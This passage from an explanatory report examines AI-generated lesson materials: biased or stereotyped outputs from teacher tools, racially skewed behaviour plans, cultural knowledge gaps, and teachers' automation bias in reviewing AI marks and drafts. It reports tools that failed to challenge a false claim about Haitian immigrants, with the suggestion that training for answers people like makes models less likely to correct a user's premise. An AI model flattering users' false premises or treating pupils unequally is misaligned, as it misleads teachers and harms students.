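| Comments that ask for a mechanical fix | 48 | 73 |
| Comments that ask for more detail or text | 18 | 28 |
| Comments that supply a correction | 25 | 56 |

People also favoured the routine tasks, but the models did so more strongly. Problems in which students examine someone's reasoning made up less than 1% of the models' output. In the fractions example, a model would be far more likely to write "Work out 1/2 + 1/3" than "Jana says that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. Explain her mistake."

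The mathematics comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because curriculum writers plan a unit's problems as a set, while each model wrote one problem at a time without seeing the others. When the researchers asked for 20 problems at once, with instructions meant to increase variety, the share of computation fell to 64%, still well above 49%. Illustrative Mathematics is also a high-quality curriculum, and a busy teacher's own worksheet might be less varied. The feedback comparison is closer to ordinary practice, although the teachers came from training programmes on writing instruction and may have been more skilled than most.

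### What do richer prompts change?

Asking a model for variety in general terms mostly changes surface details. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, these instructions produced new words and numbers, but problems about reasoning or connecting representations stayed as rare as before. Fine-tuning two small models on the human-written material didn't broaden the range of mathematical tasks either.

More specific requests produce broader lessons. Maloy, Gattupalli and Trust (2025), in *Whose Histories Will a GenAI Tool Generate?*, asked ChatGPT-4 for lessons on the Space Race. In one version they put Banks's levels in the prompt, and in another they supplied sources that teachers had chosen. Both versions included more of the history of African Americans and women, but mainly at the lower levels of Banks's scale. The content began to broaden further when the prompt also named frameworks such as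 Bloom's taxonomy.

Longer prompts alone don't seem to be enough to produce higher-order learning objectives. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* used detailed prompts that asked for hands-on demonstrations, assessment and reflection, but the objectives still clustered at "remember" and "understand". This is thin evidence, since it comes from only 15 plans on one physics topic and an automatic count of verbs. But the prompts never asked for higher-order objectives, so the result fits the idea that teachers have to name the kind of thinking they want. Maloy, who also worked on the civics study, and Trust suggested to Klein that teachers could ask for ten ways to teach a topic and then choose among them.

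### What happened in tests of tools made for teachers?

Common Sense Media (2025) assessed four products built for teachers: Gemini in Google Classroom, Khanmigo's Teacher Assistant, Curipod and MagicSchool. It rated the category a moderate risk and called the tools "invisible influencers" on what students learn. *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025) reports that the faults included activities built on harmful stereotypes, misinformation presented as fact and sanitised versions of historical events. When the testers asked MagicSchool for a picture of a "thug", it produced images of Jesus.

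CSBA's *Research highlights areas of concern with AI teacher assistants* describes a test that used the false claim that Haitian immigrants were eating pets in Ohio. Neither Khanmigo nor MagicSchool pointed out that the claim was false, and both suggested lessons linking economic conditions to Haitians' food insecurity and "survival strategies". Training models to give answers that people like could make them less likely to correct a user's premise, though the test can't establish the cause.

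Common Sense Media also ran a paired test on student behaviour plans, described in Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025). The testers gave MagicSchool and Gemini the same prompt about a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They used names common among white Americans 50 times and names common among Black Americans 50 times. The plans for the Black-coded names were more punitive overall. Gemini's plan for "Annie" recommended "consistent non-escalating responses", while its plan for "Lakeesha" called for "immediate" ones. "Kareem" got a brief instruction to define expectations and teach replacement behaviours, with no mention of positive reinforcement.

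Google and MagicSchool said they could not reproduce the result. Google still switched off the shortcut that offered such plans in Classroom while it did more testing, and MagicSchool pointed out that it tells teachers not to enter students' names.

The three quoted plans are weak evidence on their own. The comparison of the full groups is stronger, but with only 50 plans per group, a feature would have to appear in about 70% of one group's plans and 50% of the other's before chance became an unlikely explanation. The companies may also have tested a different version or looked for different features. An outside team could settle the matter by running the prompt several hundred times for each group.

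Common Sense Media's later *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the version of Gemini that Google offers to schools high risk overall, largely because of how it handled mental health and age-inappropriate content, and moderate risk for fairness. Gemini handled openly stated stereotypes well but did worse when the bias was implicit. It wrote a lesson on the California missions mainly from the Spanish colonisers' perspective. When a tester asked for fifth-grade fractions problems with an African context, it set every problem in a village, although Africa has some of the world's largest cities. Such problems would give children a false picture of the continent even if the arithmetic were correct.

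### Which places do models know less well?

Models recall facts about some parts of the world less accurately than others. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual recall, found that models of every family and size did worst on questions about Africa and Asia. North America accounted for 78% of the questions, so a model could score well overall and still do poorly on those two regions.

Gaps exist within countries too. *CARTE* (2026) tested 35 models on the regions of mainland France and found a gap of twelve percentage points between the best-known and least-known regions. In *Common to Whom?* (2026), a study of regional customs in India, only 13% to 21% of models' answers were fully correct. Most were partly correct, which makes the errors easy to miss. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) cites earlier findings that models that score well in English often fail on Indian history, law and curriculum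 facts.

Fluency in a language can hide these gaps. A model may write good Hindi without knowing what an Indian history course covers. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a test that includes 32 African and 14 Indian languages, separates the two abilities for this reason.

A model can also have learned about a culture and still not pick answers from it. *DiSCo* (2026) gives models everyday scenarios with equally plausible answers from different cultures and records which they pick. Answers from the cultures they neglected by default were also harder to elicit through prompting. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared GPT models' answers with national surveys and found that the values in those answers resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country or territory in the prompt brought the newer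 models' answers closer to its people's views in 71% to 81% of cases.

In teaching material, a model's default viewpoint often appears in the examples. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (2026), a study of Nepal's school curriculum, argues that explaining an idea through baseball makes it harder for a South Asian pupil to connect it to anything familiar. But swapping in local details can introduce errors. Readers in *TALES* (2025), a study of generated stories, spotted a named market in the Indian city of Guntur that does not exist. The default viewpoint can also distort the main account. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao and Cha, 2026) describes Hawaiian teaching content that glorified Captain Cook's relationship with Hawai'i and glossed over the harm he did.

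A tool that prompts users for local context can do much better. In *Human Experts' Evaluation of Generative AI for Contextualizing STEAM Education* (2025), experts in Ghana compared AI-generated lesson plans with those of the national curriculum body. They found the AI plans more closely connected to pupils' communities, and praised one for letting pupils answer in English or Dagbani, a local language. The official plans addressed national priorities such as inclusion more systematically.

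### Do models lean to one side politically?

Most models score left of centre on political questionnaires. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) summarises several such studies, including one in which Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 models. Another, by the company Promptfoo, placed every leading model it tested in 2025 left of centre. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites a study in which users saw a leftward slant in models' answers on American topics and preferred more neutral answers.

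Researchers and developers disagree about whether models' left-leaning political bias is a defect. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless builds in values that correlate with left-leaning principles. Meta treats the lean as a bias to remove and wants its models to explain both sides of a contentious issue.

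These results are compatible with the civics study, where the chatbots left out most of the content that American progressives usually want. A questionnaire forces a model to take a position, while a request for a lesson on the Constitution lets it reproduce a conventional textbook. A model can therefore lean left on a questionnaire and still write a traditional lesson, so its score is a poor guide to what it will produce for a class.

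### What should a balanced lesson contain?

The answer depends partly on what schools are for. Banks's scale puts social action at the top, and Trust and colleagues share the view that civics should prepare students to act. *I for One Welcome Our New Computer Overlords* (Clark and van Kessel, 2024) similarly tested whether chatbots could write "robustly critical" lessons on Martin Luther King Jr., the removal of Native Americans and climate change. A parent who thinks schools should teach how government works and leave activism to families might think a lesson is complete even if it has no code on Banks's scale, and might find a lesson at the top level partisan. State standards also differ on this, as Trust acknowledged to Klein.

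Some of the faults don't depend on that dispute. The claim about Haitian immigrants is false whatever a teacher's politics. One ChatGPT plan for a standard on equal protection by race, gender and disability left out the Americans with Disabilities Act, the main US law on disability rights, so it missed part of its own learning outcome.

Other criticisms are matters of judgement. For a lesson on the Declaration of Independence, ChatGPT suggested reading extracts from the Declaration and Thomas Paine's *Common Sense*. Trust and colleagues would have added writers such as Abigail Adams and the Black poet Phillis Wheatley. A teacher with a single class period could reasonably keep to the two documents, or drop Paine to make room for Wheatley. A one-line prompt leaves that choice to the model, so a teacher who cares about it should name the sources in the request.

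## Can instructors catch the errors and biases?

EdReports' ten providers promise that AI will support teachers. That promise relies on instructor review, in which a teacher checks the model's output and can change or reject it. Review can fail when a teacher skips it, reads a worksheet but misses the wrong answer in the key, or notices the answer but lets it stand because the software usually gets such things right.

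Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks by international experts, describes two forms of it in aviation and similar work. People overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, and they follow its advice when it is wrong. The review also cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions on a data-labelling task. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. Labelling data is very different from planning a lesson, but a teacher faces a similar temptation, because passing on a weak worksheet is much quicker than rewriting it.

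### Do teachers correct a wrong mark from an AI?

The largest experiment with teachers was about marks, not learning resources. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the experiment, which was registered in advance and involved 1,339 working teachers across Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, a list stating whether each answer was right or wrong, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10.

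The proposed mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, which deserved 8, so the 5 was too harsh. Others saw work with one right answer, which deserved 2, so the 5 was too generous. The researchers told about half the teachers in each group that a colleague had given the mark, and told the rest that an algorithm had. Teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers calculated

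grading fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|.

A teacher who corrected the mark fully had a gap of 0, and one who left the 5 in place had a gap of 3. The table shows the average gaps, with those in the last column adjusted for differences between the teachers, such as subject, age and experience.

| Proposed mark | "Colleague" | "AI" | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 | 0.30 |
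| Too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.94 | 1.82 | −0.12 |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label made the remaining gap 22% larger after adjustment (0.30 divided by 1.39). The adjusted difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 of a mark, and the unadjusted averages differ by only 0.20, or about 14%. The effect is therefore real but fairly small on a ten-point scale.

When the mark was too generous, the label made no statistically significant difference, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But when the researchers analysed both halves of the experiment together, the label's effect differed significantly between them.

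The two "colleague" figures may matter more for schools than the effect of the label. Teachers who believed that a person had given the harsh mark still gave marks that were 1.39 points from the fair one on average, although they had a list showing which answers were right. Some of this gap may reflect honest disagreement, for instance if a teacher thought one question deserved more weight. Even so, many teachers seem to have started from the 5 and adjusted it too little. A wrong suggestion can influence a reviewer whoever made it, and the AI label increased that influence only when the mark was harsh.

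### Which teachers deferred most?

The label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers under 51 (0.46 of a mark), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44), those who taught humanities (0.53) and those who rated their own technological skills highly (0.49). The researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, those who taught science and mathematics, or those less confident with technology. They warn that the ranges for some of these groups overlap, so the differences between groups are less certain than the overall result.

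In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says the pattern is worrying because the people who promote AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. The concern is reasonable, but the experiment measured age, qualifications and confidence and did not identify who promotes AI in a school.

Why teachers deferred is less clear. Megalokonomou's explanation is that "when it's being strict, people read that as competence". A statistical analysis supports this, as the marker's perceived ability accounted for most of the label's effect on harsh marks. But teachers rated the marker only after giving their own mark, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made. They also rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague in both halves of the experiment, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to its competence. Megalokonomou describes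 the contradiction herself, saying "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant" in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026).

An experiment with trainee teachers found a similar split between opinion and action, but this time it benefited the trainees. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), 273 trainees each received one feedback message on a mathematics learning goal, written by an expert, a fellow trainee or a language model, and were not told which. They recognised the model's messages 36% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. They rated the model's feedback more highly if they believed a person had written it. But when they revised the goal, the amount of feedback they used depended on its quality and not on who they thought had written it. Teachers' stated trust in AI may therefore be a poor predictor of how they will treat its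 output.

### Does the result apply to worksheets?

Goulas and colleagues tested only grading, so any conclusion about learning resources is an inference. They argue that experts who miss visible marking errors are even less likely to detect subtle flaws in teaching content.

The experiment measured the Greek teachers' willingness to overrule a suggestion. They did not have to find errors, because the list showed which answers were right. A teacher who reviews a fractions worksheet has the harder task of finding the wrong answer before deciding whether to change it.

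But the two tasks differ in ways that could make teachers better reviewers of worksheets. A worksheet has no proposed mark to start from, and a teacher may feel freer to rewrite it than to overturn a student's grade. The teacher also has to use the worksheet in class, where pupils will soon point out an answer that doesn't work. I expect some automation bias with learning resources, but the 22% figure does not apply to them.

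### Are trained reviewers better at spotting the AI's mistakes?

In a smaller experiment, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025, *AI Knows Best?*) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 untrained people recruited through Prolific to judge how well tutors had praised a student for solving a mathematics problem. Effective praise mentions something specific that the student did and links it to effort, so "good job" alone doesn't qualify. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had decided the correct answers beforehand.

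Each person judged 20 replies on each of five screens. One screen gave no advice, and the others showed GPT-4's verdict, either alone or with written reasons, highlighted words or both. The researchers arranged for the advice to be wrong on 4 of every 20 replies. The table gives the percentage of wrong judgements, split by whether the AI was right or wrong about the reply. In the "no advice" row, participants judged the same kinds of reply without seeing the AI's verdict.

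| Screen | AI right: tutors | AI right: others | AI wrong: tutors | AI wrong: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 25 | 22 | 52 | 54 |
| Verdict only | 21 | 13 | 66 | 76 |
| Verdict and written reasons | 16 | 12 | 75 | 80 |
| Verdict and highlighting | 20 | 10 | 65 | 79 |
| All three | 16 | 8 | 72 | 84 |

The tutors often overrode correct advice. When the screen showed only a verdict and that verdict was correct, they still got 21% of replies wrong, compared with 13% for the untrained group. Across all five screens, the untrained group was slightly more accurate (75% against 71%). Both groups would have done better by always following the AI, whose advice was 80% accurate. Chen and colleagues question whether such decisions need a person at all.

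Schools want a reviewer mainly to catch the AI's mistakes, however, so overall accuracy is the wrong measure here. Tutors given only the AI's verdict rejected 34% of its mistakes, the untrained group rejected about 25%, and someone who copied the AI would have rejected none.

Still, 34% is low, partly because of the advice itself. When the tutors saw no verdict, they judged 48% of the same kinds of reply correctly. These were hard cases, on which people did little better than chance, but seeing the wrong verdict made both groups worse. Adding written reasons made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was correct or wrong. A chatbot's explanation of why its worksheet suits the class could have the same effect on a teacher, though nobody tested that here.

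The experiment is weak evidence about experience. Chen and colleagues call the tutors experienced, but their average age was 22 and the oldest was 29. Participants spent about six or seven seconds on a reply without an explanation and ten to thirteen with one, so the task was very different from reading a lesson plan. The researchers also made the AI's first five verdicts on each screen correct so that participants would not lose confidence in it, which may have increased their trust.

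Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* warns that new teachers may lack the experience to evaluate what these tools produce. Robbie Torney, who directs the organisation's AI programmes, told Prothero that as a new teacher "I was not aware of what I didn't know". The warning makes sense for faults that take knowledge of pupils or of a course to notice. But experience does not seem to make teachers less likely to defer to a machine, since the effect of the AI label on the Greek teachers did not vary significantly with their years of teaching.

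### Has anyone tested teachers on planted faults?

A direct test would insert known faults into AI-written worksheets and lesson plans and count how many of the faults teachers find. The faults could include a wrong answer in the key, an invented book, a missing step or an exercise for the wrong learning outcome. No published study appears to have done this with teachers and AI-made learning resources.

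The closest evidence comes from *Exploring the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Math Education* (Kim, Park and Joung, 2025), in which trainee teachers examined mathematics problems written by ChatGPT. The trainees were very good at confirming that sound problems had no errors, but struggled to find and correct the errors in faulty ones.

One would expect that combination from people who approve most of what they see. Suppose 4 worksheets in a batch of 20 are faulty. A teacher who approves all 20 without reading them is right about all 16 sound worksheets, and so about 80% of the batch, but catches none of the faulty ones. A useful test therefore has to measure both the share of faulty items that teachers catch and the share of sound items they wrongly reject. Trainees may also improve with practice, and Kim and colleagues recommend exercises of this kind in teacher training.

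Reviewers can catch errors that occur naturally. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British classroom trial in which human tutors supervised LearnLM, a Google model for teaching, and could edit its messages before pupils saw them. The tutors flagged factual errors in five of its 3,617 drafts. In one, the model gave 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and the tutor changed it to 3. Another, written in English, included the Chinese word for "triangle".

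Tutors flagged five errors in 3,617 drafts, about 0.1%, but this count leaves out any errors they overlooked. The true rate could be several times higher and still be low. Short tutoring messages also leave less room for error than a worksheet with an answer key. The trial shows that tutors can correct a wrong number, but not how many they miss.

### What do teachers change in practice?

Records of real use show how often teachers edit AI drafts. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,349 drafts on Tutoria, a platform that writes feedback on students' short answers. The 117 teachers could accept, edit or replace each draft before the student received it.

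The 117 teachers accepted 78% of the drafts unchanged. Half of them edited fewer than 6% of their drafts, and 57 never edited any. The tenth who edited most changed about two-thirds or more of theirs.

These figures don't show that teachers reviewed the drafts carelessly, because Borchers and colleagues did not count the errors in them, so nobody knows how many of the accepted drafts needed a change. The teachers had already marked each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and the model received that mark, so it had fewer chances to make a serious mistake than a chatbot that writes a worksheet from a one-sentence prompt. Many teachers also saw only a few drafts, and a teacher who received three good ones had no reason to change them.

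Judging by the edits, length seems to have been a large part of what bothered teachers. Edited drafts averaged 48 words before editing and 41 after, and teachers often replaced an explanation with a brief correction. The shorter version can help a student who would not have read the longer one, but it can also leave out the part that would have taught them something. Review can also introduce faults. Borchers and colleagues point out that some teachers believe in learning styles, the idea that each pupil learns best through one sense, which research does not support.

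*Shiksha Copilot* (2025) describes AI-written lesson plans for government schools in the Indian state of Karnataka, which specialist reviewers checked before teachers used them. The reviewers changed little overall, and the paper treats this as a sign that the material was reliable. Light editing could equally mean that reviewers were tired, but these reviewers were clearly reading, because they found the learning outcomes superficial and rewrote them extensively. A record of which parts reviewers changed is therefore more informative than the overall amount of editing.

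Teachers in Pakistan set a similar limit on AI use. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, along with four administrators and a student. Nine of the teachers accepted AI drafts or substantial help with lesson plans, but none let AI draft the learning outcomes. They tended to hand over work that they could compare with something outside the model, such as a textbook or a marking rubric. The comparison also took subject knowledge and time, and private schools supported it more than government schools did. The researchers relied on what teachers said they did and did not observe them doing it. Still, if a request gives neither the outcome nor the textbook chapter, the teacher has little to check the result against.

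### What can a subject teacher see in one explanation?

An example from Gupta and colleagues' audit of student profiles, discussed earlier, shows both the value and the limits of subject knowledge. The audit includes two explanations that the model Qwen 2.5 32B wrote for the same physics problem. One is for a high-income student without a disability who lives in a large city and attends an Indian Institute of Technology (IIT). The other is for a disabled, low-income student from a rural area who attends a state college.

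In the problem, a lamp and a capacitor are connected in series to a 200-volt alternating supply. The lamp has 100 volts across it and uses 500 watts. The student has to find the phase angle, which measures how far the current and the supply voltage are out of step.

Both explanations make the same mistake. They subtract the lamp's voltage from the supply voltage and conclude that the capacitor has 200 − 100 = 100 volts across it. Subtraction would work for two lamps. But the voltages across a lamp and a capacitor peak a quarter of a cycle apart, so they combine like the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle:

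200² = 100² + V², so V = √(200² − 100²) ≈ 173 volts.

The explanation for the IIT student carries on from the wrong voltage and still reaches the correct angle. It divides 100 volts by the current of 5 amperes and gets 20 ohms for the capacitor, when the right figure is about 35. It divides 200 volts by 5 amperes and gets 40 ohms for the whole circuit, which is correct. Then it writes

cos φ = R / Z = 20 / 40 = 0.5, so φ = 60°.

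Here R should be the lamp's resistance, which is missing from the explanation. That resistance is 100 / 5 = 20 ohms, which happens to equal the wrong figure for the capacitor, so the mistake doesn't change the answer.

A teacher who compares only the final angle with the answer key would approve the explanation, but a pupil who learned the method from it could get the next problem wrong. If the supply were 250 volts and the lamp stayed the same, the subtraction would give the capacitor 150 volts and 30 ohms. A pupil who used that 30 as R would calculate 30 / 50 = 0.6 and an angle of about 53°, instead of the correct angle of about 66°.

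A physics teacher can catch this by reading the steps. The subtraction is a familiar mistake, and the numbers are also inconsistent, because 20 ohms of resistance and 20 ohms from a capacitor combine to about 28 ohms, not 40. A teacher from another subject who is covering the class is much less likely to catch it.

Software can also miss reasoning errors when the final answer is correct. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3 Flash could find reasoning errors in AI-written solutions to competition mathematics problems. The model found them in 93.5% of cases when the final answer was wrong, but in 83% when it was right. The researchers suggest that question writers check whether a common mistake happens to give the right answer, and change the numbers if it does. Changing the supply from 200 to 250 volts would stop the mistake from giving the right answer here.

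### Why does unequal treatment not show in one explanation?

The two circuit explanations also differ in reading level, which knowledge of physics does not help an instructor notice. The explanation for the IIT student has a reading grade of 18.66, and the one for the state-college student has a grade of 8.42. The simpler text describes what a lamp and a capacitor do at such length that it is cut off by the researchers' length limit soon after the faulty subtraction, before it gets to the angle.

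A teacher who saw only the simpler text would notice that it breaks off, but would have no reason to object to its reading level, since plain language is usually good in a physics explanation. Someone would have to compare the two texts to see the ten-grade gap between them.

The opening sentence of the simpler explanation includes a promise to make it accessible to "a student from a rural area", and the opening of the other mentions a prestigious institution. A teacher who read either sentence could object that the model was guessing ability from background. But a model can adjust a text without including such a sentence, and the sentence does not show how much easier the text is than another student's.

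This pair is an extreme case, chosen to illustrate the problem, and the audit's average gaps for income and disability were below one grade. The equations may also have inflated the higher score, because a readability formula can treat a run of symbols without full stops as one very long sentence. The figure's caption lists the state-college student's schooling as Hindi-medium, but the printed profile lists it as English-medium. The caption is probably wrong, since the model's reply also refers to an English-medium education. This matters because schooling in Hindi would be one possible reason for simpler English.

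Common Sense Media's testers had the same difficulty with behaviour plans that varied with a student's name. When Torney read the plans for names common among Black Americans one at a time, his reaction was "these model outputs are pretty good". He noticed the differences only when he compared the full set with the plans for names common among white Americans. Simplified texts for struggling readers raise a similar problem over time. Torney told Prothero that a pupil who gets them for a whole year will not progress towards grade-level reading, although each text may be a sensible choice at the time.

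### How many outputs would a comparison need?

Reviewing one item at a time can find errors, and sometimes an open stereotype, but it cannot establish that a model treats groups of learners differently. That takes a comparison, and small differences need a large one. For two independent groups of outputs, the usual approximation is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²,

where n is the number of outputs in each group and d is the effect size (Cohen's d). The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it will detect a real difference of size d four times out of five.

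A tester would need about 175 outputs per group to detect GPT-4o mini's income effect for the American profiles (d = 0.30) and about 356 per group for the Indian ones (d = 0.21). If a teacher compared one explanation for each of 30 pupils, half of them from poorer families, the chance of detecting the American effect would be roughly one in eight.

A paired test can reduce the work. If some problems always produce harder text than others, comparing the two explanations of each problem removes that variation. The number of pairs needed is roughly n × (1 − r), where n is the number of explanations an unpaired test would need in each group and r is the correlation between the two scores in a pair.

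| Effect size (d) | Independent outputs per group | Pairs if r = 0.5 | Pairs if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 175 | 88 | 35 |
| 0.21 | 356 | 178 | 72 |

If the two scores in a pair are uncorrelated (r = 0), pairing saves nothing. The correlation depends on the model and the task, so a tester would have to estimate it from a small trial.

Pupils in a real class differ in reading and arithmetic as well as income. If a teacher found that poorer pupils had received simpler worksheets, she could not tell whether the model had responded to their needs or to their background, and checking more worksheets would not solve this problem. A paired test does so by keeping the stated needs the same while varying the background.

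## What happens to students when teachers use AI-made materials?

To learn how AI-made materials affect students, researchers have to give an AI tool to some teachers and not others, then compare their students. Counting the faults that teachers miss isn't enough, because students can learn a lot from a flawed worksheet if the teacher explains it well, and they can also find a flawless worksheet boring. Few researchers have compared students in this way. In a Stanford review from November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues counted 52 studies with strong causal evidence on generative AI in education, and only 12 concerned tools for educators.

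### What did the Turkish trial find?

*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a draft by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth released in June 2026, reports the trial closest to ordinary lesson preparation. The trial ran for ten weeks in spring 2025 in a chain of private schools in Turkey, and the analysis covers 193 teachers and 2,816 students. According to *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, on the education blog publicanpolicy, the researchers randomised 85 whole subject departments in 14 schools because colleagues in a department often share materials.

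Some departments carried on as usual. The others got an hour of training and a customised version of ChatGPT, which had access to material from the national curriculum and ready-made options for tasks such as planning and homework. Some of these departments also got weekly emails showing teachers how much they had used the tool.

Students whose teachers had the tool found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their intrinsic motivation was 0.11 standard deviations lower, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Average exam results did not change significantly.

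Students of lower-performing teachers did worse. The researchers classed teachers as lower-performing if their classes had lower marks before the trial than those of colleagues in the same department. Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good* reports that these students' exam scores fell by 0.129 standard deviations and their confidence by 0.183. An average student would drop to about the 45th percentile in the exam and the 43rd in confidence. Students of stronger teachers suffered no reliable harm and may have gained slightly.

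The exam marks clustered near the top, which makes the difference between the two groups less certain. A strong student who understands a little less may still get full marks, so the exam could have missed some harm in the better classes. The researchers also did not measure motivation before the trial. Random assignment makes groups similar on average, but with only 85 departments, one group could have started with somewhat more motivated students.

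Edutopia's November 2026 article *Using AI for Lesson Planning* reports a much larger sample of more than 500 teachers and about 14,000 students in 24 schools. The 14,000 is probably the number of student-course records, since each student took several courses.

### Did weaker teachers use the drafts as they were?

Barshay (2026) reports in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* that Sungu suspects stronger teachers treat AI output as a first draft and adapt it, while weaker teachers are more likely to use it unchanged. The tool's logs fit part of this explanation. About 66% of conversations were for preparing materials such as homework and tests, and 16% were for instructional support such as correcting misconceptions. The median conversation had two prompts, whereas the American teachers in Walkington and colleagues' study needed about four to personalise a single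 mathematics problem with ChatGPT.

But a teacher can rewrite a worksheet in a word processor, and the logs would not record it. The explanation also holds only if stronger teachers edited more than weaker ones, and a median across all conversations can't show whether they did. The researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials, so they don't know how many errors the drafts contained or how many the teachers removed. The trial therefore tested the effect of access to the tool, not the effect of teachers reviewing its output.

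The exam results could also have other explanations. A class with lower marks than its neighbours may have a weaker teacher or weaker pupils. If the pupils are weaker, lessons that a model writes for a typical pupil would suit them badly, even if their teacher edited as much as anyone else. The remedy would then be to give the model better information about the pupils, since more careful proofreading would achieve little.

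The fall in motivation may have a different cause, since it appeared in the sample as a whole. Sungu told Barshay that using AI-generated material means "losing your personal voice". If that is right, a teacher could correct every error in a lesson and still leave it dull. Edutopia reports that students were less motivated the more intensively their teachers used AI, which fits this explanation. However, teachers chose how much to use the tool, and those who were short of time or had a bored class may have used it more.

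### What difference does AI use in the control group make?

Teachers in the control group could use any other AI tool, so the trial compares a particular chatbot with whatever teachers chose. It does not test teaching with AI against teaching without it.

If every AI tool had the same effect on students, this would make the measured effect too small:

measured difference = (share using AI in the tool group − share using AI in the control group) × effect of using AI.

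If, hypothetically, 80% of teachers in the tool group and 30% in the control group used AI, the measured difference would be half the real effect, so a measured drop of 0.11 would mean a real drop of 0.22. *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, FutureEd's reprint of Barshay's column, reports that for this reason Sungu thinks the findings may understate the risk of relying heavily on AI.

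The formula fails if the tools differ. This chatbot, built on the now outdated GPT-4o, may have produced duller lessons than the tools that teachers would have picked. Motivation fell most among students of teachers who already used AI heavily before the trial. The drop should have been smaller among these students, because heavy users in the control group presumably kept using their own tools, so the two groups should have differed less in their total use of AI. Heavy users may have taken up the new chatbot more eagerly, but the result could also mean that the chatbot itself was part of the problem.

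### How much time do AI tools save?

The case for these tools has rested mostly on saving teachers time. The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds trials in schools, has published two trials of lesson planning with AI, and the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) evaluated both. The first tested ChatGPT with science teachers of 11- to 13-year-olds (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024, *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*). The second, in autumn 2025, tested Aila, a planning assistant from the publicly funded Oak National Academy, with teachers of 7- to 11-year-olds. The table draws on NFER's *ChatGPT for lesson planning and preparation* and the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*.

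| | ChatGPT (2024) | Aila (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 259 | 464 |
| Length | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Comparison group | No generative AI | Any AI tool except Aila |
| Weekly planning time with the tool | 56 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Weekly planning time without it | 82 minutes | 3 hours 19 minutes |
| Time saved | 31% | 24% |

The ChatGPT figures cover only science lessons for two year groups, so the minutes are not comparable across the two trials. Independent assessments found no loss of quality in the lesson resources in either trial. Neither trial's published results include pupils' learning or motivation, the outcomes that suffered in Turkey.

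Aila's 24% saving in planning time is surprisingly large, because teachers used the tool for only about 7% of lessons in an average week, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*. Even if Aila had cut the planning time for those lessons to zero, they would have to take more than four times as long to plan without it as other lessons to account for the saving. Some probably would have taken much longer, because Aila is meant for planning from scratch, but many teachers still had to spend time adapting its output.

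Two features of the design may have inflated the figure. Teachers recorded their own time in weekly diaries and knew which group they were in. The researchers also asked both groups not to look for new resources on Oak's website, and only the Aila group had Aila as a substitute. The foundation has high confidence in the finding and points out that teachers who used Aila more saved more time.

Teachers who were new or unsure of their subject saved the most time with Aila. They may also be the least able to judge a draft, and if Sungu's explanation is right, the teachers who save the most time could be those whose students are most at risk. But new teachers aren't necessarily low-performing, and no trial has measured both time saved and learning in the same classrooms.

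Checking also uses up some of the time saved. Sungu uses AI to create games and polls for his university courses and says the output looks great until he notices that "the numbers don't make sense". By the time he has fixed it, he has saved no time. *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (Kenney, 2026) reports a survey in which half of teachers said AI had reduced their workload, but only a third said it had reduced their hours, and one in ten said it had added to their workload.

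Edutopia cites a study from Woodland Academy Trust, a group of English schools, which found that AI can reduce planning time, raise teachers' confidence and support inclusive teaching. It also cites a survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation in which 64% of teachers said AI improved the materials they adapted to students' needs. However, teachers' impressions are weak evidence of students' results. In Turkey, teachers' views on whether AI helps learning did not change on average while their students' motivation fell. Sungu and colleagues call this a principal-agent problem because teachers save time while students bear the harm.

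### When has AI helped students learn?

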